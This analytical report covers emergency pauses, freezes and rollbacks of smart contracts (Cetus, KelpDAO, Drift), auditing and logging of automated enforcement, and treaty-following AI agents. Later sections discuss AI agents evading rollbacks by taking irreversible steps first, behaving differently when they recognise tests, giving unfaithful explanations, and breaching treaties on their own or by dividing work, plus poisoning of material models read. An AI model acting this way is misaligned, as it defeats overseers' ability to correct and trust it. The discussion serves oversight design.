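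Some networks now try to stop bad transactions before they take effect. Developers specify outcomes that should never occur, such as a healthy account falling into default in a single transaction. The network simulates each transaction and drops any that would produce one. Elem and Talmon report that the network Linea adopted such a system in January 2026. They write that it produces no false positives by construction, but this is true only if the developers have written the rules correctly. If they fail to account for an unusual but legitimate transaction, the system will block it.

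### Freezing stolen money

When a pause comes too late to prevent a theft, the stolen money can still be frozen. On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that the thief moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators froze the rest.

The validators did this without a vote, by changing a configuration file so that their computers rejected the thief's transactions. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* describes how the company Mysten Labs also proposed code that would have let a chosen "recovery" transaction skip the usual signature checks. Mysten withdrew the proposal within hours after an outcry.

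The community nevertheless approved a recovery a week after the theft. The Sui Foundation's *Cetus Incident Response Onchain Community Vote* records that validators with 90.9% of the stake, the tokens that give them voting power, voted yes. The foundation abstained. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, notes that the vote was meant to last a week but ended after two days because support was so strong. The money went to an account that needs four of six signatures, shared between Cetus, the foundation and a security firm. Like a company's emergency patch, which had been unacceptable, the recovery amounted to taking money from an account without its holder's signature, but it became acceptable once the validators had voted for it.

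The Arbitrum network acted later and recovered a smaller share. On 18 April 2026, attackers took tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO and used them as collateral to borrow ether from the lending service Aave. BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* reports that Arbitrum's security council froze some of the ether shortly before midnight, New York time, on 20 April. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) values the frozen ether at $71.1 million.

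Arbitrum's Security Council had to create a way to freeze the stolen money because none existed. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that members replaced the contract that receives messages from Ethereum with a version that could impersonate any sender. They used it to transfer the money in the thief's name to an address that nobody controls, and then restored the original contract. Only a decision by Arbitrum's token holders can release the money.

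The largest test came on 29 October 2026, when thieves moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Tether, Circle and two other issuers froze roughly $2.67 billion of their own tokens, and Arbitrum's council froze some more. International Business Times UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that another $2.4 billion was in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

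| Theft | Stolen | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetus, May 2025 | $223 million | $162 million | 73% |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | $71 million | 24% |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | 42% |

The share of stolen money that a freeze catches depends a good deal on where the thieves happened to leave it. Arbitrum's council took more than two days to act and still froze $71 million, while on Sui the thief moved $61 million out of reach before the validators acted. A freeze is also useless until somebody notices the theft, which took six days after $625 million was stolen from the Ronin network in 2022.

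### Counting the rescues

Elem and Talmon first excluded cases that no emergency power could have helped, such as frauds by a project's own founders and the collapse of the Terra currency. That left 601 exploits with losses of $9.6 billion. Somebody used emergency powers to intervene in 130 of them, about a fifth of the cases, which accounted for $7.51 billion, more than three-quarters of the losses. The interventions did not necessarily save most of this money, because large thefts attract more attention and many of the interventions came after the thief had left.

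To measure success, they checked 52 of the interventions against official reports and other records.

| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A committee with a defined mandate | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or other collective decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The success scores are not good evidence that slower decisions contain thefts better. The score appears to be the share of the money saved, since Cetus scores 73%. In two of the five collective cases, Cetus and Gnosis Chain, a quick freeze had already secured the money, and the later decision only returned it. Elem and Talmon describe the group as small and mixed, and closer to a record of recoveries than of containment.

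The difference between keyholders and committees is more interesting but is based on only nine committee cases. Projects that set up a formal committee may also be richer and better monitored than those that leave the keys with the core team. The 52 cases were the best documented ones rather than a random sample, and failed rescues by small projects are less likely to leave good records.

Measures aimed at one account or one function seem to do no worse than broad measures, such as pausing a whole service or network, and they let everyone else carry on. The broad measures had a median success of 10% and a mean of 40.4%, because at least half saved little while a few saved nearly everything. The narrow ones had a median of 25.8% and a mean of 43.5%, and were slightly faster.

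### Whether one person, a committee or a vote should decide

A well-designed committee of keyholders can provide both speed and safety, so choosing between one keyholder and several need not mean trading one for the other. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance each year of having their key stolen and an 80% chance of answering an alarm within an hour. If these events are independent, the formula for *k* of *n* sensors also applies to signatures.

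| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year | Chance that enough holders answer in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 80% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 99% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 94% |
| Nine of twelve | Less than one in a billion | 79% |

Requiring two of five keyholders to act does better than a single key on both counts, because any two can act while the others sleep. The figure for nine of twelve is not a believable estimate of the real risk, since keyholders may use the same software, work for the same company or fall for the same trick.

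The trading platform Drift created an emergency committee of five to protect users' money. Two signatures were enough to authorize an action, and there was no time lock to delay it. On 1 April 2026, a thief used the committee's powers to take $280 million. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, quotes Drift's statement that an attacker had made "a rapid takeover" of those administrative powers. The attack involved durable nonces, a feature of the Solana network that keeps a signed transaction valid for later use, so someone can obtain two signatures on different days and use them together.

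Voting can also be abused, because on many networks anyone can buy votes. In September 2026, an attacker spent $20,199 on tokens of Neutron, a network that its developers were winding down, and used them to pass a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". According to Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, this gave the attacker control of two applications and led to initial losses of $9.5 million, more than 400 times the price of the votes. The attacker kept only about a fifth of that, because Neutron's operators paused the network and validators stopped the neighbouring Cosmos Hub for over 24 hours. The Cosmos Hub halt secured about $2.2 million, but it also prevented everyone else from using that network.

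Holders of these powers may also use them for purposes other than stopping theft. Elem and Talmon list two such freezes by token issuers. Tether blocked $182 million in accounts linked to Venezuela's state oil company in January 2026, and World Liberty Financial, a venture associated with the Trump family, blocked $107 million held by the entrepreneur Justin Sun. Whether these freezes were abuses is disputed. Either way, anyone who accepted the tokens as payment was relying on the issuer's goodwill as well as the code.

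Elem and Talmon combine these considerations in a formula for the expected cost of an emergency power:

*C* + Σ Pr[*h*] × (*T* × *D*(*h*) + *B*).

*C* is the loss of trust from merely having the power to intervene, Pr[*h*] is the chance of an attack of type *h*, *T* is the time to contain an attack, *D*(*h*) is the damage per unit of time, and *B* is the disruption the intervention causes.

If a service holds $100 million and an attack drains $1 million a minute, the service loses $30 million when a single keyholder takes 30 minutes to stop it, $75 million when a committee takes 75 minutes, and everything when stopping it requires a vote. With a 5% chance of such an attack each year, the expected annual losses are $1.5 million, $3.75 million and $5 million. The single key therefore saves $2.25 million a year compared with the committee. But if whoever steals the key can take the whole $100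 million, the single key is worse when its yearly risk of theft is more than 2.25 percentage points above the committee's. In the table of signatures, the difference between one key and two of five is about 2.7 points.

If a key can only pause the service, a thief who steals it can inconvenience users but can't take their money. The service can therefore give the power to pause to one person who can act quickly, or to a monitoring program, and reserve the power to change the contract for a committee. Even the power to stop a service needs some protection. The lending system MakerDAO, now called Sky, had a module that could shut it down completely, and later retired it. Elem and Talmon mention the risk that someone would trigger such a module maliciously, and the enormous work of unwinding everyone's positions afterwards.

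### Time locks in practice

A time lock is most useful against a thief who has already obtained the keys. QuillAudits reports that Drift switched to its committee with no time lock on 27 March, five days before the theft. If every change of administrator had required a 24-hour wait, anyone watching the ledger would have had a day to notice that a stranger was about to take control. QuillAudits sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument does not depend on its product. A wait gives protection only if someone is watching and someone can cancel the change.

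The same wait also delays urgent repairs. According to Robby Greenfield, a participant in Arbitrum's forum, Aave's voters could not adjust its lending limits fast enough during the KelpDAO theft, while about $8 billion was exposed. Publishing a repair in advance may also show attackers where the flaw is, giving them until the end of the wait to exploit it.

Arbitrum lets its security council change the software without the usual waiting period. When someone found a bug in October 2025, the Arbitrum Foundation notified the council at 12:23 p.m., and the council had installed a fix by 2:30 p.m., according to the foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025).

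The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (24 May 2026) describes a flaw in a time lock itself. A function could have cancelled the right of Arbitrum's bridge to submit proposals to the time lock, and without that right the network might have been unable to carry out its voters' decisions. The council repaired the contract in just under three days, and no money was at risk. The case is a warning to designers of any safeguard, because code meant to slow down dangerous changes can also block necessary ones.

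These cases suggest that stopping a contract should be quick, since the people affected can resume later, but that changing it or moving somebody's money should be slow unless the committee can explain why waiting would make the loss permanent. The KelpDAO freeze roughly followed this pattern. The council immediately moved the ether to a place where the thief could not use it, and left who should have it to a vote.

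### Whether a pause destroys the promise

Critics object that a contract somebody can pause is no longer immutable. People use smart contracts so that they do not have to trust the other side, but a pause function requires them to trust whoever holds the key. The power to pause matters even if nobody ever uses it, because a government or a criminal can pressure the keyholder. The KelpDAO freeze is an example. Greenfield supported it, but pointed out that nine people had shown they could act in the name of any address that sends messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, and that nothing limited this ability to recovering stolen money.

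One reply is that many networks were never as immutable as their users supposed. A Bybit survey of 166 blockchains, which Elem and Talmon cite, found that 16 could already freeze funds and 19 more could add that ability with small changes. VeChain, one of the networks on Bybit's list, objected that its validators block addresses only under authority from a 2019 community vote. That arrangement makes it harder for a single official or criminal to block an address, though the effect on the address's owner is the same.

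Limiting an emergency power can preserve most of a contract's value as a commitment. Suppose a contract must repay a $1 million loan on a fixed date, and a keyholder can only pause it, for at most three days. A corrupt keyholder could delay the payment, which at 5% interest costs the lender about $410. If the keyholder can rewrite the contract, the lender can lose the whole million. A delay might hurt a borrower more, for instance if it stopped her from adding collateral while prices were falling. Some lending services can therefore suspend forced sales while still accepting repayments and deposits.

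Limiting the scope of an intervention also helps. When counterfeit tokens appeared on the Flow network in December 2025, validators first halted the whole network. They then reopened it with restrictions on 1,060 addresses, fewer than one account in 10,000, instead of cancelling everyone's recent transactions.

A limit on duration is harder to set. If the power to intervene expires on a fixed date, no one can use it when a flaw is discovered later, as happened with Balancer's older pools. Elem and Talmon recommend that the power should end only when the code has reached some milestone, such as a mathematical proof of its correctness or a long period in which no one has claimed a reward for finding a serious flaw. They also want committees to seek a new mandate at intervals. But if a committee can renew its own mandate, its power may never expire. Their comparison with constitutional law illustrates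 the risk, since Israel has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency that it declared in 1948.

After the KelpDAO freeze, several people in Arbitrum's forum asked for published rules on when the council may act, who may ask it to act and how soon a vote must follow. Such rules would matter most in unclear cases, such as when there is a popular demand to take money from someone who merely exploited the wording of a contract. The freeze did not test whether the council could resist such a demand, because nobody in the forum defended the thief.

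It is uncertain how much users care whether contracts can be paused or reversed. Elem and Talmon ran 271 forum and social media posts through a program that scores emotional tone, and the average was almost exactly neutral. Posts about particular rescues, such as those by StakeWise and Flow, were more positive than posts about emergency pauses in general. But such a program cannot distinguish anger at the thief from anger at the council, and people who left a network because of its emergency powers would not be in its forum.

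### Undoing what an AI agent has done

Chan and colleagues propose *rollbacks* for AI agents, which are systems that void or undo an agent's actions. In their hypothetical company, agents do most of the work, and a manager can restore the earlier version if an agent makes a mistake when updating someone's pay or reorganising internal data. They leave open when an action should be undone, and propose rollbacks only to keep that option available. Rollbacks are useful even if few others adopt them, whereas a shared language for agents is useful only if others use it too.

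A system that can reverse its actions has to record the state before each one and have a second action that undoes it. Reversing a salary change in a database is simple, but reversing a payment to another company requires that company's bank to cooperate. An agent's software could carry out reversible actions at once and hold the others until a person approves them.

Some actions cannot be reversed. An agent cannot take back a trade secret that it has emailed to a competitor, and restoring a file that it then deleted doesn't help. After the Cetus theft, Sui's validators could return the funds that remained on their network but not the $61 million that had left it. Reversal also gets harder with time because other people act on the mistake. If payroll has paid the wrong salary and the employee has spent it, somebody must still collect the debt after the database is restored.

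Advanced agents might learn which actions can be reversed. A thief who expects a freeze moves the money to another network first, and an agent with goals its owner would not approve of could likewise begin with the steps that nobody can undo. A rollback therefore protects better against honest mistakes than against an agent trying to defeat it.

Users may also take less care if they expect mistakes to be reversed. Suppose that checking an agent's work costs its user 5 and reduces the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2%, and that each mistake costs 100. The check saves 8 on average, so it is worth making, and the total cost is 7. Now add a rollback that recovers 80 of the 100 lost to each mistake, but whose disruption costs other people 60. The check now saves the user only 1.6, so the user stops checking. The user's cost falls to 2, but mistakes are five times as common and other people lose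 6 on average, which raises the total from 7 to 8.

Charging the user for the disruption solves the problem in this example. Each mistake then costs the user 80, so checking is worthwhile again, and the total falls to 6.6, below what it was without a rollback. Offering everyone free reversals may leave people worse off, even if it is popular.

Smart contracts are an imperfect guide to how pausing and reversal will work for AI agents, because a theft from a blockchain leaves a public record and the stolen tokens sit at an address anyone can watch, while an agent's mistake in a company's accounts may go unnoticed for months. Sun and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on blockchains, which already involve real money and adversaries. Researchers could give some agents on a network a period in which their transactions can be reversed, give others none, and compare the two groups' losses and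 how carefully their owners supervise them.

### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act requires a way to stop smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. It binds whoever sells such an application or deploys one for others. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the contract must have robust access controls, match the agreement it carries out and have a mechanism for safe termination or interruption. The transaction data and code must also be archived so that someone can later examine what happened. The article would not have applied to Cetus or Balancer, because they are exchanges and do not carry out agreements to share data.

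The European Commission has proposed deleting this provision. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) reprints the Commission's reasons: there are no agreed standards for terms such as "robustness", it is unclear how a seller should assess its own compliance, and a termination mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains whose records nobody can alter. The Frankfurt School (2026) supports the deletion because it considers the provision impracticable.

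The Commission's point about public blockchains is weaker than it sounds, because a pause function only makes the contract refuse new transactions and leaves past records unchanged. Balancer's newer pools had one on several public networks. The law does not specify who should control the pause function, which the thefts from Drift and Neutron suggest is the more dangerous question. A company could meet the requirement for safe termination with a single badly protected key.

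Brando Benifei, who drafted the committee's opinion in June 2026, wants to keep Article 36. He accepts that the legal uncertainty needs attention but argues that removing the whole framework would leave a gap in the rules for automated data sharing. The proposal to remove it is separate from the Digital Omnibus that postponed parts of the AI Act. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* reports that the changes to the Data Act were still under negotiation in July 2026, so the article remained law.

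## Audits, tests and records

People can pause or reverse enforcement only once they know it has gone wrong, so they need ways to check it. Before a commitment takes effect, the parties need to know whether the device does what they agreed. While it runs, they need to know that it is still the device they approved. After it imposes a penalty, someone must be able to find out why, and who is responsible for any mistake. A device is *auditable* if outsiders can answer these questions without relying on the owner's word.

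### Checking a program before it takes effect

In a code review, programmers who did not write a contract check it for mistakes, usually with software that searches for known faults. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) describes such audits for 23 clients, which found 246 defects.

Auditing software finds much less when people don't also read the code. Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, tested five tools against 127 damaging attacks. The tools detected only reentrancy flaws, in which a contract pays out money before it updates its records, so the recipient can call it again and collect twice.

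Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification. Such a proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs tried. But the proof cannot show that the specification matches what the parties meant.

Suppose two towns share a reservoir and agree that neither will use up more than 100 units of water a month. Each leaves a deposit, which a program pays to the other town after a violation. The programmer writes *W* for the amount a town draws and specifies that the town loses its deposit if and only if

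*W* > 100.

A verifier proves that the program does exactly this. However, one town cleans some of its water and returns it to the reservoir. If it returns *R* units, the condition should have been

*W* − *R* > 100.

Although the proof contains no error, the program takes the town's deposit in a month when the town draws 130 units and returns 50, for a net use of only 80.

A reviewer who compares the program with the specification will miss the mistake too, while one who starts from the agreement might catch it. A trial run would probably catch it. The towns could let the program read the real meters for some months and record the penalties it would have imposed, without moving any money. They would discover the problem the first time the program recorded a penalty against a town that had kept to its limit.

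Trial runs are weak evidence about rare faults. A program with a 22% chance of imposing a false penalty each month would still have about a one in twenty chance of going a year without one. Running the program on old meter readings provides more cases quickly. But nobody has a reason to cheat or attack a program that moves no money, so neither method tests how it would cope with an opponent.

### Audited contracts and later thefts

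Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, compared 776 financial services built from smart contracts with a record of attacks up to April 2022.

| | Services | Attacked at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 563 | 23 | 4.1% |
| Not audited | 213 | 33 | 15.5% |

Attackers hit the unaudited services almost four times as often, but the audits may not be the reason. Teams that pay for an audit are probably more careful in other ways. Suppose audits had no effect, and careful teams had a 2% chance of being attacked and careless ones a 20% chance. If 90% of the audited teams and 25% of the others were careful, attackers would hit 3.8% of the audited services and 15.5% of the unaudited ones, very close to the real figures. The comparison could also understate the effect of audits, since audited services may hold more money and attract more thieves. A better comparison would match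 services by age, size and the team's record.

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) examined 218 exploits between January 2022 and March 2026, with total losses of $7.76 billion. In 105 of them (48%), the victim had had at least one public audit, and these cases made up about 55% of the losses. Neither share shows whether audits work, because both leave out the audited projects that nobody exploited. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, audited services were much safer than the rest, but 41% of the attacked services had still been audited, because most services had an audit.

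Stolen keys and phishing accounted for 44% of the money lost in Beyer's data. An ordinary audit covers one version of the code and does not examine how people store their keys or approve transactions. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit by tricking its keyholders into approving a disguised change to a contract. Auditors had checked the contract but not the interface through which the keyholders approved changes. This theft accounts for a third of all the losses at audited projects.

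Beyer counts nine of the twelve largest losses at audited projects as outside the scope of a normal audit. Eight seems a better count, because his nine include an $80 million theft through reentrancy, a fault that auditors routinely look for. In the other three of the twelve, he writes, the thief used code that had changed since the audit, that the auditors had not been asked to check, or that they had not examined fully. Beyer is with Oak Security, a security firm, so he has an interest in finding that audits work within their limits, but most of the causes he lists are fairly clear.

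The parties to a commitment should ask an auditor to examine the code and also who can change the program and how. They also need to know that the audited version is the one in use. The auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the code, which is a short string calculated from the file. If anyone alters a single character of the file, the fingerprint changes. Anyone can then calculate the fingerprint of the running program and compare it with the published one.

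### The server that Knight Capital missed

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because one of its computers was running the wrong version of a program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace the function and reused the software switch that had turned on the old code. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers.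 Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders for the new service turned on the old function in the eighth server. Without a working counter, the function kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, but this turned on the old function there too.

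Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function and reported an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace it would have passed the limit in about a second. Its main monitoring tool did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

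Knight had reviewed its own controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the legal requirements. The reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router failed. Then, in October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without looking for similar weaknesses in others. An audit of an enforcement device could fail in the same way if the auditors test only the device's existing safeguards and never ask which ones are missing.

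### What market regulators require

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block duplicate orders, orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders with a mistaken price or size. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

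The European Commission's rules for algorithmic trading are more detailed, and address most of what went wrong at Knight.

| Failure at Knight | European requirement |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation | A designated person reviews each important change, and the firm records who made it and who approved it |
| The old function kept sending orders | The system switches itself off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee restarts it |
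| No program enforced the account's limit | The firm automatically blocks orders that would endanger its own risk limits |
| Staff did not act on the e-mails | The system raises an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event, and staff must respond in time |
| Staff had no procedure for stopping the router | The firm can cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately |

Firms must also test their programs separately from live trading. Once a year, they must check that their systems can handle twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. A designer could adapt most of these rules to an enforcement program by applying them to penalties instead of trading orders.

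### Whether these rules prevent errors

There is little direct evidence that the market rules have reduced mistakes. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) measured the effects of the SEC's requirement, introduced in November 2011, that brokers check customers' orders against credit and capital limits. The checks slowed orders down and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Other traders then had more time to update their prices, which made trading cheaper. This finding does not show whether the checks reduced the number of mistaken orders.

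The *Regulatory Report Card* (2014) from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University gave the SEC's economic case for the rule 15 points out of 60. The SEC had described a few alarming errors but offered no evidence that checked orders contained fewer of them, and it set no goals for judging the rule later. Mercatus pointed out that some exchanges publish lists of the erroneous trades they correct. Researchers could use these lists to compare error rates before and after the rule, although they would have to separate its effect from that of the other reforms that followed the 2010 flash crash.

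Enforcement records mainly show uneven compliance. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put the fines in the rule's first decade at about $80 million, less than a fifth of what Knight lost in one morning. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, still reports in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that some firms set no reasonable limits or kept no record of their annual review. In Europe, the markets regulator ESMA found that most firms had controls but that some of these were not robust, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA (2026) has since issued non-binding guidance to national supervisors, including advice on the use of AI in trading.

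Such controls partly worked at Citigroup in May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell shares worth $58 million created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of this. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares gradually over the day, which limited sales to $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

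The order had raised 711 alerts. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of these were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss without reading, and the pop-up window showed only 18 lines at a time. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped the whole sale, but Citigroup did not have one.

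### Why inspecting a model's weights is not enough

Reviewers cannot read a language model line by line as they can a smart contract. The model's weights are billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no single number contains a rule such as "wait for the deadline before imposing a fine". Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular concepts, but they cannot work out from the weights alone what it will do in every situation.

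The weights are only part of an AI agent. Chan and colleagues use the term *agent instance* for a model running on behalf of a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances with the same weights can behave differently. For example, one might only be able to draft a fine while another can seize a deposit. Approving the model therefore does not show that either agent is safe to use.

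Behavioural tests examine the whole agent. Testers can give it simulated cases that include false alarms, forged evidence and pleas for an exception, and count its mistakes. This works well for common faults, but if an agent goes wrong in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of finding the fault. Testers can improve the odds by searching for difficult cases, as an opponent would.

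An agent that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by mixing simulated cases into the agent's ordinary work, as long as its decisions in those cases have no real effect. They also have to repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, because a clean result applies only to the version they tested.

### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

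OpenAI established only on 20 July 2026, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face, that its own agents were probably responsible. If two companies or states had bound themselves to punish attacks automatically, the victim's system could have punished the wrong party during a week of uncertainty.

Chan and colleagues propose several ways to link an agent to someone who can answer for it. *Identity binding* confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. As with a car's licence plate, the owner's name can stay private until an authority needs it. An *agent ID* would identify a particular instance of an agent and could include certificates specifying, for example, which tools the instance may use and how independently it may act.

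These identifiers are useful only if other people's systems recognise them. Someone can also strip identifying data from an agent's messages, so a service that relies on identifiers would have to turn away agents without them. That could work when an agent is trying to sign a contract or open an account. It would do less against an agent that breaks into a system, since an intruder does not present identification. In that case, the developer's records of what its agents did are a better starting point.

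European trading firms must already be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order they send. An enforcement agent's log could similarly record, for each penalty, the reading that triggered it, the version of the rule, the evidence the agent used and the name of anyone who approved it. An investigator could then leave out a suspect reading and run the case again to see whether the result changes. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

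The owner of a log may want to alter it after a mistake. The software can make such changes detectable by including in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it, and regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider. Changing an old entry would alter every later fingerprint, so the last one would no longer match the outsider's copy. This method does not detect events that were never logged. To find missing trades, European firms compare their records with those of exchanges and brokers, and an agent's owner could likewise compare the agent's log with a bank's record of payments.

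Chan and colleagues also propose incident reporting for agents, by people or other agents. The reports would help owners of similar agents fix a fault before it affected them. Readers could not tell from the reports which agent is safest unless owners also published how many penalties each agent had imposed. A company that reports five misfires may simply be more honest or more active than one that reports none.

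### Monitoring without giving away secrets

Companies and states may refuse an audit because their records contain secrets. An auditor from a rival company, for example, could learn enough from an inspection to copy what it saw. Sellers of information face a similar problem, which economists call Arrow's information paradox. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it.

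*Conditional Recall* describes a partial solution that uses a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Suppose two companies have agreed to limit how much of a chemical they make. Each loads its production records into such an environment. A program that both have approved adds up the amounts, reports only whether the company kept to the limit, and deletes the records. The hardware gives the other company cryptographic evidence that it ran the approved program, a process called remote attestation.

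This method is also practical for AI. *Conditional Recall* cites a slowdown of at most 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, so a language model could act as the private inspector and read documents that a simple program could not interpret. Remote attestation can then confirm which model read the documents, but not that its judgement was sound.

It also cannot show that a company handed over all its records. If a factory left out a night shift, the program would correctly add up an incomplete list. The isolation can fail too. Researchers have recovered secrets by observing the timing of a computer's operations or its memory use. The companies would still need to check the totals against outside evidence, such as deliveries of raw materials.

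### When openness helps a violator

Publishing how a commitment works can make it easier to evade. Suppose smuggling earns 30 per shipment, the fine is 500, and an inspector opens one shipment in ten. If the inspector chooses at random, the expected fine is 50, which is more than smuggling earns. But if smugglers learn which shipments the inspector will open, they can put their goods in the others and avoid the fine.

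Traders need to know the rule and the penalty, but not which shipments the inspector will open. If the selection stayed completely secret, though, the inspector could spare friends. To prevent this, the inspector can choose the shipments in advance, add a long random number to the list and publish a cryptographic hash of the result, a short code from which nobody can recover the list. After the inspections, the inspector publishes the list and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash.

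Keeping the trigger itself secret is more dangerous. A rival may set the system off by accident, and a threat it does not know about cannot deter it, as with Perimeter. A better compromise is to publish which act is forbidden and keep only the locations of some sensors secret, although even this makes faulty sensors harder for outsiders to discover.

### Who acts on a warning

Good records do not prevent harm if nobody has the time and authority to act on them. Knight's 97 e-mails went to a group of employees, none of whom had the job of responding. If Knight's loss had built up evenly, each minute of delay would have cost about $10 million. The FCA found that the staff who monitored trading at Citigroup were too slow to pass on alerts. A warning about an enforcement program should go to a named person who can stop it, and if that person does not answer within a set time, the program should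 stop automatically.

How easily staff can dismiss a warning also matters. FINRA recommends that employees who release an order after a soft block write down their reasons, and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. It also recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger. An organisation with an automatic penalty could combine such tests with the occasional false alarms that keep its supervisors alert.

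## AI agents and chips that enforce treaties

No court can force a powerful state to comply with a treaty, so compliance depends mostly on reputation and fear of retaliation. Two proposals would build enforcement into the technology a treaty regulates. One is to design AI agents that refuse orders to break the treaty. The other is to attach a processor to AI chips to block computation the treaty forbids.

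### How a treaty-following agent would decide

*Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents that obey their state except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. The parties would agree on the treaty's text, and each would use only agents designed to follow it.

An agent loyal only to its state causes trouble even for an honest government. It might break a treaty on its own initiative because it expects its state to benefit, and other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to. Human officials sometimes refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press. A loyal agent would be less likely to do either. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human helpers did.

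Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on the parties' electricity networks, and an official asks an AI agent to map the software that controls a foreign power station. The agent first looks for possible breaches in the goal and in its own plan. It finds the relevant article and works out whether "attack" could include preparing for one. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or tribunal rulings. It then estimates the chance that the mapping would be a breach. If that chance is higher than the treaty allows, the agent refuses and may suggest another way to get the information.

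Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If agents may take any action with less than a 5% chance of breaching the treaty, 1,000 actions with a 4% chance each will result in about 40 breaches. A team of agents could also breach the treaty by dividing the work. One might map the network, a second write the code and a third send it, with each concluding that its own part is legal.

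### Whether the agent's reasoning can be trusted

Language models already do fairly well at international law. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock trial for law students. The entries received average to superior scores, though the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation.

A good answer does not show that the model used the right method. *Treaty-Following AI* recounts tests in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The models correctly described how to identify such a rule, but further questioning revealed that they had relied on a general search of the literature, including reports by non-profit groups, instead of looking for evidence of what states had done.

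The parties could leave this problem unsolved and test the agents until everyone accepts their decisions, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently afterwards.

An opponent could also corrupt the material an agent reads. Under the usual rules of interpretation, a treaty's meaning depends partly on how states apply it after signing, so a state could publish false records of that practice. A pro-Russian propaganda network called Pravda has already produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models, and later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Agents would be safer if they accepted evidence of state practice only from an archive that all the parties had authenticated.

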